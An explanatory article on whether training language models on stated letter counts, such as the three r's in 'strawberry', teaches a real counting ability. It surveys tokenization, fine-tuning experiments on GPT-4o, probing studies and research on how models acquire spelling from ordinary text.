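# Whether training on stated facts teaches language models to count letters

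## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, which includes sentences about spelling such as "The word strawberry contains three r's". After enough training on that sentence, the model will predict "three" when someone types "The word strawberry contains". It is unclear whether the model has then learned something about the word's letters, or a way of counting them, that also works on other questions, or has learned only a strong tendency to continue this sentence with "three".

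The example is well known because chatbots used to fail on it. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, cite a wrong count of the r's in "strawberry" by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. The leading models now get it right, although *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 they could still fail on slight variants, such as "strawberry" misspelt with an extra r. The paper also offers evidence that developers had trained models directly on the question. If they did, a right answer is very little evidence that a model can count letters.

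### Tokens in place of letters

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks the size of a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The model receives these numbers instead of individual letters. Developers usually build the list with byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches its planned size (*Tokenization*). That size is typically between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Models use tokens to save computation, since they have to run once for every token they produce. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the answer "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which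 takes six predictions in tokens and would take 25 in letters.

The tokenizer of GPT-4 splits strawberry into str, aw and berry. It forms these pieces based on frequency, so they need not match syllables or units of meaning. The model receives them as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, which do not indicate the letters inside each piece. The single letter r has its own number, 81, which bears no relation to the other three. To count the r's, a model would need to have learned that token 496 contains one r, token 675 none and token 15717 two, and then add them up. *CUTE* (2024), a set of tests of how well models handle the characters inside their tokens, states that models have no direct access to those characters and can only infer them from context during training.

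Strawberry is not always split the same way. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer, which splits it into st, raw and berry, according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). A space before a word can also change the split. *Tokenization* gives the example of "unbelievable", which GPT-4 receives as three tokens when it stands alone and as one in the middle of a sentence. The same may happen to strawberry in the training sentence. There would then be one token with three r's instead of three tokens with one, none and two, but counting them would be just as hard because the model would still receive a number rather than letters.

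### From the token to the answer

Each token number selects a token embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token as it enters the model. These lists are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The model then processes them in a series of stages called layers. Each layer updates the list at every token, drawing on the tokens before it, and the updated list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Barolo illustrates the difference with the word "bank", which has the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit, but very different hidden states by the end of processing. After the last layer, the output head turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the answer at the last token of the prompt, which is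 called the answer position.

Next-token training adjusts all of these numbers together. Xu and Ma give the usual notation. For a context C of m tokens, the model, with weights θ (its adjustable numbers), assigns to a continuation of n tokens the probability

P(x₍ₘ₊₁₎ … x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ | C) = ∏ₜ P_θ(x₍ₘ₊ₜ₎ | C, x₍ₘ₊₁₎ … x₍ₘ₊ₜ₋₁₎), with t running from 1 to n,

so that each token depends on everything before it. Training changes θ to make the tokens that really came next more probable. For the step that matters in the strawberry sentence, the quantity to be made small is

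−log P_θ("three" | "The word strawberry contains").

The training error on this sentence depends only on the probability the model gives to "three", and it falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. A model that counts the r's and a model that has stored the answer have the same error if they give "three" the same probability. Next-token training therefore does not directly favour counting letters, at least as long as the model can store the answer.

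Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It suits this experiment because the researcher decides which facts to include and which to leave out. Conde and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the number of r's in several thousand words and found that it also got better at counting some other letters.

### Four outcomes and their tests

At least four different things could be true of a model trained on the strawberry sentence, and each has its own test question.

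| Outcome | Test question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The word strawberry contains …" | three r's |
| Rewording | "How often does the letter r occur in strawberry?" | three times |
| New words or letters | "How many r's does orchard contain?" or "How many a's does strawberry contain?" | two; one |
| Other tasks | "What is the last letter of strawberry?" | y |

In completion, the model must reproduce the trained words. In rewording, it is asked for the same fact in words that the training text did not use. Success on either is recitation, meaning that the model repeats a stated fact, exactly or in paraphrase, without inferring anything from it. Success on new words and letters, or on other tasks, is an ability, meaning that the model answers correctly where training never stated the answer. Conde and colleagues give the example of a person who learns to count the r's in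 a word and can then count the a's or the m's too, because they have learned how to count letters.

Tests for ability need carefully chosen words. The test word must be held out, meaning kept out of the training set, or the model may recite the answer. The right answer should often be something other than "three", since a model that has learned to reply "three" to every question about r's would otherwise pass. Orchard, which has two r's, is therefore a better test word than raspberry, which has three. Plurals can be a problem for the last-letter question. If a tokenizer splits a plural into its stem and a separate s, the last letter is its own token, and a model can name it without having learned anything about the letters inside the stem.

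Naming the last letter is one of many other possible tasks. Xu and Ma asked their models four questions about each word: how often a given letter occurs, whether a given string is part of the word ("raw" is part of strawberry and "rae" is not), how many characters it has (ten) and how many different ones (eight). A person can answer all four by looking at the spelling. If training has stated only how often letters occur, the other three questions can test whether the model has learned anything like the word's spelling.

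### Facts about how words are discussed

A model can learn some facts about the word "strawberry" without any access to its letters. The word often appears near "jam", "cream" and "shortcake", and since 2024 it has also appeared near "how many r's" and "three". Linguists have long held that the words around a word are a good guide to its meaning, and Barolo describes how embeddings rest on this idea, with tokens that occur in similar contexts receiving similar lists of numbers. But the process doesn't require these patterns to reflect meaning. Through next-token training, a model learns that "three" follows "strawberry" and "r's" in the same way it learns to associate "strawberry" with "shortcake". Such patterns may be true, but they are facts about how people discuss words.

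People learn such facts too. Someone who cannot read Greek can be told that *thalassa*, the word for sea, contains two sigmas in Greek script. They can then repeat the fact and correctly answer a reworded question, such as how many times sigma occurs in the Greek word for sea. But they may not know what a sigma looks like or where the two appear in the word, and the fact doesn't help them count the sigmas in any other Greek word.

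The same holds for the model. A table with one entry, pairing "strawberry" and "r" with "three", would be enough for completion. It would also be enough for rewording, provided that the model can already recognise "contains three r's" and "how often does r occur" as being about the same thing, and a model trained on a great deal of ordinary text has had ample practice with paraphrase. But the table would not help the model count the r's in "orchard" or name a word's last letter. Passing a paraphrase test therefore shows that the fact is not tied to one wording, but not that it rests on any knowledge of the word's letters.

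A model also could not work out the last letter of *strawberry* from the stated fact that it contains three r's, because *mirror* also contains three r's and ends in r. Stating more counts would not help, since *listen* and *silent* have identical counts for every letter and end differently. A model could memorise all the letter counts for every word in the dictionary and still be unable to spell any of them.

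A model can also count letters correctly in new words without being able to spell them. If it had learned how many r's each token contains (one in "str", none in "aw", two in "berry"), it could add up the numbers for any word made of familiar tokens. Conde and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning teaches something like this. It would be a real ability, because it gives right answers that nobody stated, but it would only count r's and wouldn't help the model name a word's last letter. A model might also name last letters from what it has learned about endings and rhymes, yet be very bad at counting.

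Training on stated facts could still produce an ability. A model trained on a single sentence can reduce its training error just by storing the answer. But when the training data gives counts for thousands of words, a rule that works token by token may fit the data more compactly than thousands of separate entries. The model may also have already learned some spelling from ordinary text, which the new training can build on. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model stores the counts or learns a rule.

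### Information inside the model and its use

Tests of behaviour don't show how a model gets from the question to the answer. To study this, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers, separate from the model, trained to read a property from the model's hidden states. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech. Given the hidden state at each word of "The cat meows for dinner", it should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. A probe that counts r's should return three from the hidden states at "strawberry".

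*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separates four things people mean when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry information about something; the information may be useful for the system's goals; it may be in a usable format, one that later stages of processing can easily read; and the system may use it, meaning that the state has a causal effect on later processing. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, the signal that leaves the eye contains information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before it is useful. A state can also be relevant and easy to read while the rest of the system does not use it.

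Carrying information is an especially weak condition for letters. The token number 15717 carries complete information about the spelling of "berry", since anyone with the tokenizer's list can look it up. A simple probe that reads the count directly from a hidden state also shows that the format is convenient, but not that the model uses the information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the standing objection to probes, that correlations are easy to find and do not guarantee that the model represents the thing in question. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, therefore requires separately that the system use the information in the state to perform the task.

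For the strawberry question, a usable representation is an internal state that several tasks draw on, so that changing it changes the model's answers to those tasks. This definition is stricter than Baker and colleagues' usable format, and it includes their condition of actual use. It also requires more than ability, because a model could count r's with one mechanism and name last letters with another, and so pass both tests without a common store of letters. Testing for a usable representation requires intervening on the hidden state that seems to hold the letters of "strawberry" and checking whether the model changes its answers about both the count and the last letter.

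### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers have long argued about a similar contrast. Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, held that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays stupidly. Ryle expected the reply that the opponent had acquired only "verbal habits" and did not really know the maxims. He answered that even a player who considers the right maxim at the right moment may not see how to apply it, and that a further maxim about applying maxims would itself need to be applied. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject the distinction and argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that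 it is a way in which one could swim oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a difficulty for this view. A beginner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too" now knows such a fact but may still be unable to swim. Defenders often answer that one must know the fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this answer obscure or suspect that it presupposes the knowing how it is meant to explain. The two sides also disagree about whether knowing how requires ability. The encyclopedia reports that some would say a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play, though she no longer can.

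*Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies Ryle's terms to language models, using them to separate the facts needed for a problem from the general strategy for solving it. The strawberry question can be answered without settling the dispute, because tests define the four outcomes. Suppose a model completes the sentence and answers the reworded question but fails on "orchard". A follower of Ryle might say that it has the fact but lacks the skill, while Stanley and Williamson might say that it lacks a further fact, or lacks it in the practical form. Both sides would predict the same answers from the model, and both would need the same experiments to find out whether training on stated facts ever produces a different outcome.

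## What training on letter counts teaches a model

### What the training error rewards

Before fine-tuning, a model gives some probability to every possible answer. Suppose it gives "three" a probability of 0.2 after "The word strawberry contains". The training error at that step is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the error falls to 0.11, and at 0.99 it is 0.01.

The correction after each example also starts from the model's probabilities alone. Training works backwards from the scores the output head gives each possible next token. As the score of "three" rises, the error changes at the rate p("three") − 1. For any other token k, the rate is p(k). In the example, the correction raises the score of "three" with a strength of 0.8 and lowers the other scores in proportion to their probabilities. Two models with the same probabilities receive the same correction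 to these scores, even if one uses a stored answer and the other counts the letters.

The two models differ in the computation that leads to the scores. The correction changes each weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the scores. If a model already has some way to get from the word to its letters and from the letters to a number, the correction can strengthen it. Otherwise, the correction can do little except connect the word directly to the number. What the model learned earlier may therefore help determine whether it learns to count or stores the answer.

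For N words w₁ … w_N with counts c₁ … c_N, fine-tuning minimises the average error

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P_θ(cᵢ | wᵢ).

L can fall somewhat before the model has learned anything about particular words. Suppose that 60% of the training words have one r, 30% have two and 10% have three. A model that ignores the word and always gives these three probabilities has an average error of 0.90, compared with 1.10 for a model that treats the three answers as equally likely. Longer words also tend to contain more r's, so a model that can tell long words from short ones can do slightly better. To rule out such shortcuts when measuring counting in 16 models, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, had to choose examples in which word length, repeated letters and the letter in question did not predict the answer.

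Shortcuts cannot bring the error to zero, however. For that, the model needs the right number for every word in the training set.

### Three ways to fit the same counts

At least three different solutions would do this. The simplest is a table of words and their counts, with entries such as strawberry 3 and orchard 2. Even this takes more storage than it seems to, because the same word can be split into different tokens. After a space, GPT-4's tokenizer splits strawberry into stra and wberry, and in capitals it produces ST, RAW, B and ERRY. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* lists such variants, which together use 22 different tokens. The table needs a separate entry for each sequence of tokens, unless the model has already learned that the sequences all stand for the same word.

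Another solution stores a number for each token and adds the numbers up:

r(strawberry) = r(str) + r(aw) + r(berry) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

The training text gives only the total, not the three numbers in the sum, and many other entries fit that total, such as 3 + 0 + 0. Other words narrow the choice. Suppose the tokenizer splits blueberry into blue and berry. Its count of two gives r(blue) + r(berry) = 2, and if the training set also includes the fact that blue has no r, then berry must have two. That leaves one r for str and aw, and another word containing either token can show which of them has it. Each training word gives an equation, and tokens that occur in many words soon have only one possible value. A token that occurs in only one training word may end up with a wrong entry, which causes no errors until the token appears in another word.

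The remaining solution is a procedure over letters. It spells the word, compares each letter with the one in question and counts the matches. For a word with letters ℓ₁ … ℓₙ and a queried letter q,

count(w, q) = Σᵢ [ℓᵢ = q],

where the bracket is 1 if the two letters are the same and 0 otherwise. In s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, the letter r matches at positions 3, 8 and 9. This also relies on memory, since the model must already know how each token is spelled. But a stored spelling can serve questions about any letter and about the order of letters. The procedure also takes the letter as an input, whereas the sum above has r built in.

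All three give the right answer for every training word. They come apart on other questions:

| Solution | Held-out word made of trained tokens | Held-out word with an untrained token | Another letter | Another task, such as the last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of words | No better than before | No better than before | No better than before | No better than before |
| Sum of per-token counts of r | Right | Unreliable if the untrained token contains an r | No better than before | No better than before |
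| Procedure over letters | Right | Right if the model knows the token's spelling | Right | Better if the task draws on the same spellings |

A model might also combine two methods, storing answers for a few famous words and computing a sum for the rest. Other methods fall between the two. For example, a model that stored 26 numbers for each token, one per letter of the alphabet, could count any letter in any familiar token without storing the order of the letters.

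### Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the letter r

Conde and colleagues drew 7,790 words at random from a public list of English words, with an even spread of word lengths, and asked GPT-4o for the number of r's in each. It got 1,188 wrong, or 15.25%. They then fine-tuned it on pairs of words and counts, leaving the 7,790 words out of the training set. After fine-tuning, it got about 58 of the 7,790 wrong, or 0.74%.

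The model learned to work out letter counts for new words and was not just reciting memorized ones. It got 99 in 100 held-out words right, and memorized counts would not cover those words. Guessing from word length or from the most common answer would not reach that accuracy either.

Summing per-token counts explains the result well. English words share many of their tokens, so a few thousand training words could teach the model the counts for most tokens in the test. But if this were all the model had learned, training on r should not have helped it count other letters, because the number of r's in a token doesn't determine the number of m's.

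Conde and colleagues therefore also tested the model on letters it had not been trained on. For m, the failure rate fell from 11.77% to 1.60%, a drop of about 86%, which is close to the 95% drop for r, the letter used in training. For a, the failure rate barely changed.

The gain on m is surprising because every training example was a question about r. A model that always reported the number of r's, whatever letter the question named, would have fitted the training data perfectly and then failed on most words containing an m. GPT-4o evidently did not learn this shortcut, so the fine-tuning must have built on something in the model that already took the queried letter into account.

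This suggests that GPT-4o already knew a good deal about spelling and that training on r taught it to use that knowledge better. Work on smaller models makes this plausible. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families on words in which a letter occurred one, two or three times. The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing, but probes could read the correct count from hidden states at the end of the word more than 80% of the time. If GPT-4o also encoded counts that it failed to report, training on r could have improved a counting process shared across letters, which would have improved its counting of m too.

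But then *a* should have benefited too. The same objection applies to the more modest suggestion that fine-tuning mainly taught the model what kind of reply to give, since the reply format is the same for every letter. *A* may be a special case because it is a word as well as a letter, which may make questions about it harder to process, or because it often occurs more than once in a word. Conde and colleagues' failure rates do not test either idea. A mixture of solutions could fit all three letters, with exact per-token numbers for *r* and a general improvement that extends to *m* but not to *a*, but a mixture with an unexplained exception could fit almost any result.

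### Why the errors do not look like failed recall

Error rates without fine-tuning give a baseline for judging what fine-tuning changes. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Tairan Fu, Conde and colleagues gave 10,000 random words to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and six open models from Meta, Mistral and Google, and asked them to list the letters of each word with their counts. A word counted as an error if the count for any letter was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half.

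If a model answered by recalling stated facts, it should make fewer errors on common words, because they appear more often in spelling lessons, word games and discussions of language, where the text might state a count. Fu and colleagues compared eight models' errors with each word's frequency in a collection of about a trillion words. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relation. Recall should produce a clearly negative value, but the values for the eight models lay between −0.05 and 0.02.

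The models made more errors when the count was harder. For most models, the best predictor of errors was the number of letters in the word minus the number of different letters, which is 10 − 8 = 2 for strawberry. Its correlation with errors ranged from 0.45 to 0.72. Models did fairly well on letters that occurred once and much worse on letters that occurred twice or more. Recall wouldn't explain this difference, because a stored "three" should be no harder to retrieve than a stored "one".

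The argument from frequency relies on word frequency as a measure of how often the training text states a word's letter counts. It is probably a poor measure, because hardly anyone writes down how many r's there are in "orchard", however common the word is. But if the text contains no stated count for most of these words, models cannot have recalled their correct answers for them either. Recall remains plausible for the few words whose spelling has become a topic of its own, most obviously "strawberry". Fu and colleagues even put its full list of letter counts into their prompt, as an example of the format they wanted.

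Evidence that a model is not recalling answers does not show that it is counting. Most letters occur in a given word once or not at all, and Fu and colleagues point out that models may favour the answers that are usually right. This would also produce errors on repeated letters. Datta and colleagues observed an extreme form of this bias in their Qwen and Gemma models, which nearly always answered "1".

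Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, checked the pattern on a much larger scale. They built questions from 175,000 character strings, with equal numbers at each length from four to ten, and tested seven models. When asked to count a given letter, the models were right less often as the true count rose (an average correlation of −0.31) and as the word grew longer (−0.21). The number of tokens in the word hardly mattered (−0.05). For one of the Llama models, though, the true count made almost no difference.

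Fu and colleagues also studied words in which a letter occurs exactly twice, comparing those with both occurrences in one token to those with the occurrences in two tokens. If the models had been adding up stored counts for each token, the first case should have been easier because it requires no addition, but error rates were similar. Except for Mixtral-8x7B, the models also seldom reported letters that a word did not contain. So before fine-tuning, these models could mostly identify which letters a word contained but made mistakes in counting them. This fits the idea that GPT-4o had spelling information it could not fully use.

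GPT-4o counted every letter correctly in 83% of Fu and colleagues' words, but counted the single letter r correctly in only about 85% of Conde and colleagues' words. These results are odd together, because if each letter carried a 15% risk of error, far fewer than 83% of words should have been entirely correct. Differences in the word lists and prompts may explain part of this. Fu and colleagues' prompt asks for a list of letters and counts, so the model writes down each letter before giving its number, while an answer that is only a number contains no written steps.

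The direction of the errors suggests that the gain on m could come from better guessing rather than better counting. When models miscounted a letter that occurred once, they usually gave a number that was too high. When the letter occurred two or three times, they usually gave one that was too low. If training on r mainly made GPT-4o more likely to answer "one", the failure rate on m would fall sharply, because few English words contain more than one m. The failure rate on a would fall less, because a repeats more often, in words such as "salad" and "banana". This could explain the difference between m and a, but it could hardly explain the result for r, where a failure rate of 0.74% requires right answers on words with two or three r's as well.

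### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest missing control needs no further training. Conde and colleagues held out words but did not report results by token. OpenAI makes GPT-4o's tokenizer public, so researchers could sort the 7,790 test words into those made entirely of tokens from the training set and those with at least one new token. If the model adds up per-token counts that it learned in fine-tuning, it should do well on the first group and fail about as often on the second as it did before fine-tuning. The informative words in the second group are those in which a new token contains an r, since a model that assumed unknown tokens had no r's would still count the rest correctly. If the model uses spellings it already knew, its results should be similar for both groups.

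Invented words such as "brorrel" would not be a substitute, because a tokenizer would split them into ordinary tokens and the model could add up the letter counts it had learned for each token. No training text states the number of r's in "brorrel", so a right answer would rule out a memorized table of words, but the held-out dictionary words have already ruled that out.

Sorting the errors by the true count would test the guessing explanation. If the gain on m came almost entirely from words with one m or none, and the error rate on words such as "hammer" and "summit" stayed the same, training mostly changed how the model guesses. Improvement on words with two m's would suggest that the model had learned to count.

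Fine-tuning on shuffled counts would show how much of the gain comes from practice with the form of the question. The words and questions would stay the same, but each word would be paired with the count from another word, chosen at random. The model would still learn to reply with a small number and how often each number occurs, but the data would contain no information about spelling. If errors on m also fell after this training, the reason would be unrelated to letters.

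Testing a model on other letter tasks would show whether it had learned counts or spellings. Besides counting a given letter, models tested on *CharBench* must count the different letters in a string (five in "balloon") and find where a letter first or last occurs (the last n in "cinnamon" is at position 7, counting from zero). Uzan and Pinter found that the original GPT-4o was right 89% of the time on the counting task and between 63% and 66% of the time on the other three, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Knowing how many r's each token contains doesn't help a model find the first r in a word. If training on r improved that task, it must have made the order of the letters more available to the model, at least in part.

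In the position tasks, but not in counting, models also made more errors when the letter was in a longer token. Models seem to be worse at locating letters inside long tokens than at identifying which letters those tokens contain. A model could therefore get much better at counting while remaining bad at position, and a test of counting alone would not show this.

None of these tests measures the model's internal representations. To measure them, researchers would train probes for the number of r's, m's and a's before and after fine-tuning. If the probes read the number of m's equally well both times but the model's answers improved, fine-tuning would have improved the model's use of information it already had. If the probes improved, the model would have gained information or put it into a more readable form. The experiment would need an open model, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's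 weights. Datta and colleagues list fine-tuning among the things they had not tested. The nearest result is in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), which used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training on counting tasks this way raised accuracy without changing how the early layers represent the count.

A single failure rate also doesn't show how consistently a model answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 recent models elementary tasks in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they had only an 85.8% chance of getting all four versions of a task right four times each. Most of the remaining failures involved images, and the tasks were not mainly about letters, but the same measure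 would suit a model fine-tuned to count. Letter counting has remained uneven in public products. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported in June that Google's AI Overview still said there were P's in the word "Google".

### Question-and-answer pairs and plain sentences

Conde and colleagues trained on words paired with counts, which is effectively practice at answering the test question. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) also uses exercises. It turns ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, one of which asks for the number of characters in a passage and gives the total as the answer. No published study appears to have trained a model only on plain sentences about letter counts and then tested it on held-out words.

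Question-and-answer pairs and plain sentences can state the same facts, but they train a model differently. When developers fine-tune on pairs, they usually measure error only on the answer, so nearly all of the correction applies to the count. In a plain sentence, they measure error on every token, including "The", "word" and "contains", and only one token is the count. A model trained on pairs has also practised answering questions, which is how it is tested. A model trained on sentences might fail the test despite having learned the counts, because it hasn't practised giving them as answers.

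Word order also affects what the model can learn. In "The word strawberry contains three r's", the number comes before the letter. When the model has to predict "three", the letter has not yet appeared, so the model cannot use a procedure that counts a given letter. If the training text has one such sentence for each of the eight different letters in strawberry, seven have "one" as the count and one has "three". The best possible prediction gives "three" a probability of 1/8, with an error of 2.08, and skill at counting cannot lower that error. The model can still learn to predict r after "strawberry contains three", but the test question gives the letter and asks for the count.

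The difficulty disappears if every sentence is about r, because the letter never varies. It also disappears if the sentence names the word and the letter before the count, as in "In strawberry, the letter r occurs three times". The model then has the same information when it predicts "three" as it would have after a question. A fair comparison would fine-tune one copy of a model on sentences of this kind and another on question-and-answer pairs with the same words and counts, then test both on held-out words and other letters. If only the copy trained on pairs could count the r's in new words, the form of the training text would be responsible, since the facts were identical.

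## How models learn spelling from ordinary text

Fine-tuning on counts of r also made GPT-4o better at counting m, which suggests that it had already learned something about spelling. Since the model receives only token numbers, it must have learned this from patterns in those numbers, and there are two views about which patterns matter.

On one view, a model memorises spellings as stated facts, so it can spell a token only if its training text spelled that token out somewhere, as in "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y". On the other view, a model can infer a token's letters from how the token is used, for instance from which tokens appear next to it or can replace it, even if no text spells it out.

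### Whether training text has to state a spelling

Long (2025) defends the first view in *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a LessWrong post. GPT-4o receives "strawberry" with a space before it as the single token 101830. Long points out that the model cannot count the letters in this token and has to rely on something it memorised about it. In replies to readers, Long makes the stronger claim that a model cannot spell a token that was never spelled out in its training data. Long's example is "riedenheit", the end of the German word *Zufriedenheit* (contentment), which ChatGPT failed to spell or reverse.

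This example is weak evidence. Long noticed that ChatGPT did spell "riedenheit" when asked, "Can you spell 'riedenheit' letter-by-letter?" Tokens that are rarely spelled out in text may also be rare in text overall, so both views predict failures on them.

One reader replied that ordinary text contains plenty of indirect evidence of spelling. Code may show that cutting "strawberry" at the w and "raspberry" at the p leaves the same remainder. Capitals and misspellings such as "strawbery" split the word into different tokens, and a model that learns to treat all these as the same word has learned something about its letters. In reply, Long agreed that a model could work out a spelling from such hints, but said it would still have to memorise the result for each token. A footnote to the post withdraws, as "too strong", an earlier statement that the model could answer only by memorising that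 token 101830 has three r's.

How much a model can learn about letters from text that doesn't spell words out remains an empirical question, and the abilities of large models do not settle it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly spelled 999 of 1,000 common single-token words, and that its only error was "beckend" for "backend". Liu, Garrette and colleagues had already found, in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), that the largest version of Google's PaLM model could spell more than 99% of English words, which they called the "spelling miracle". They listed possible sources in web text, including pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists, typos and words written with dashes between the letters, but did not measure any of them. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often web text spells words out. GPT-4's training data may therefore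 have included explicit spellings of all 1,000 words.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters (weights), on the spellings of 10,000 words and tested it on other words. When they let training change the whole model instead of only the part that writes the answer, accuracy on rare words rose from 65% to 90%. On the most common words it rose only from 66% to 68%. Rare words consist of several tokens, many of which also occur in the training words, so the model could learn the spelling of each piece. Common words are mostly single tokens, so holding out the word also holds out its token. Stated spellings therefore helped with new words made of familiar tokens but helped very little with tokens whose spelling was not stated. This supports Long on fine-tuning. But the model could already spell about two thirds of the common words, and it must have learned most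 of that from ordinary text.

### Spelling errors as evidence

Models' spelling mistakes suggest that they infer at least some spellings. *The "spelling miracle"*, another forum post, reports that an early version of GPT-3 correctly spelled 420 of 500 randomly chosen tokens. Many of its errors sound right, such as A-L-I-N-E for "align" and M-O-H-A-M-E-D for "Mohammed". Others begin and end correctly but go wrong in the middle, as in M-A-N-S-T-E-R-D-E-R for "manslaughter". If the model had memorised a stated spelling of "align", it would probably not have produced "aline".

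The post sketches how a model could use a few explicit spellings to infer others. If a model has learned to spell "the", and "this" often comes shortly after "the" in alphabetical lists, the model can infer that "this" probably also starts with "th". Rhymes in songs and poems give similar evidence about endings, although rhyming words can be spelled differently, as "beat" and "complete" are. This would explain why GPT-3 did better at the beginnings and ends of words. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models, which named the first letter of a token correctly more than 94% of the time but became less accurate with each later letter. Meta's LLaMA3-8B still spelled 94% of the tokens without error, while the similarly sized Amber-6.7B managed 59%.

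Liu and colleagues found spelling errors that come from grammar. They trained image generators to draw signs with given words, using T5 to process the request. For 23 irregular past-tense verbs, such as "began" and "chose", the generators added -ed in 11% of the images, producing words such as "fighted" for "fought". Generators that received the request letter by letter never did this. T5 had apparently encoded that "fought" is a past tense, and the generator filled in the letters that past tenses usually have.

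### The first probes of token embeddings

Two earlier studies tested whether token embeddings contain information about spelling. In one of them, *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe to spell a token from its embedding alone. The probe learned from 32,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and was tested on 1,000 others. It spelled 32% of the held-out tokens perfectly using embeddings from RoBERTa-Large (2019) and 33% using embeddings from GPT2-Medium (2019). With random numbers in place of the embeddings, it spelled none perfectly.

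Part of this success came from similar words, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed the closest neighbours of each test token and all words with the same root from the training set, accuracy fell to 18% and 17%. The embeddings still held enough information to spell about one token in six exactly.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, tested something easier, whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet, so the probe for o should output yes for "cool" and no for "cat". They measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed letters and false alarms. Half of the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score about 50. The best model, GPT-J, scored 93.7.

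That figure is too high. Sato and Sasano report that it applies only to the letter z. Kaushal and Mahowald's breakdown by letter fits this correction. Only the easiest letters (j, w, x, q and z) scored above 93, while u, a, o and e scored between 83 and 86, so an average of 93.7 is unlikely. Sato and Sasano measured GPT-J again over the whole alphabet and got 88.0% accuracy, which fell to 84.0% when they also prevented the probe from using token length.

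Kaushal and Mahowald proposed two causes, one of which is grammar. About 12% of American English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that can recognise adverbs can often guess the y. To measure the effect of grammar, Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on grammatical labels alone. The better of two versions scored 61, compared with 50 for randomly assigned labels, so grammar explains some of the letter information in GPT-J but far from all of it.

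The other proposed cause is that the same word appears as many different token sequences, such as d, icion and ary for the misspelling "dicionary". In a sample of web text and other writing, a long word had 213 different splits on average, mostly because of misspellings and other variants. Knowing the word's spelling would let a model recognize all of these sequences without learning each one separately. Kaushal and Mahowald tested the idea on simple word embeddings, which are much smaller than a language model. Splitting 5% of words at random raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token became too rare in the small training set.

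*The "spelling miracle"* objects that this explains why spelling would be useful to a model, but not how the model learns spellings during training. Both studies probed finished models whose training text may have contained any number of explicit spellings, so neither could show which of the two views was right.

### Training models on altered text

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, avoided this problem by training their own models on text they controlled. They mainly used nanoGPT, a small 12-layer model, trained from scratch on about 13 billion tokens of web text. Like Kaushal and Mahowald, they then probed its token embeddings for each letter. They gave tokens with and without the letter the same distribution of lengths to rule out length as a shortcut. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

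On normal text, the probe was right 66.7% of the time. It did best on tokens of up to three letters (80.4%) and worst on tokens of seven or more (62.3%).

Next, they replaced every token in the vocabulary with a random string, the same one each time. "She dreams she is dreaming" became something like "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". The altered text keeps its grammar and the relations between words, but a word's letters are no longer related to its meaning. Training on this text lowered accuracy to 53.8%.

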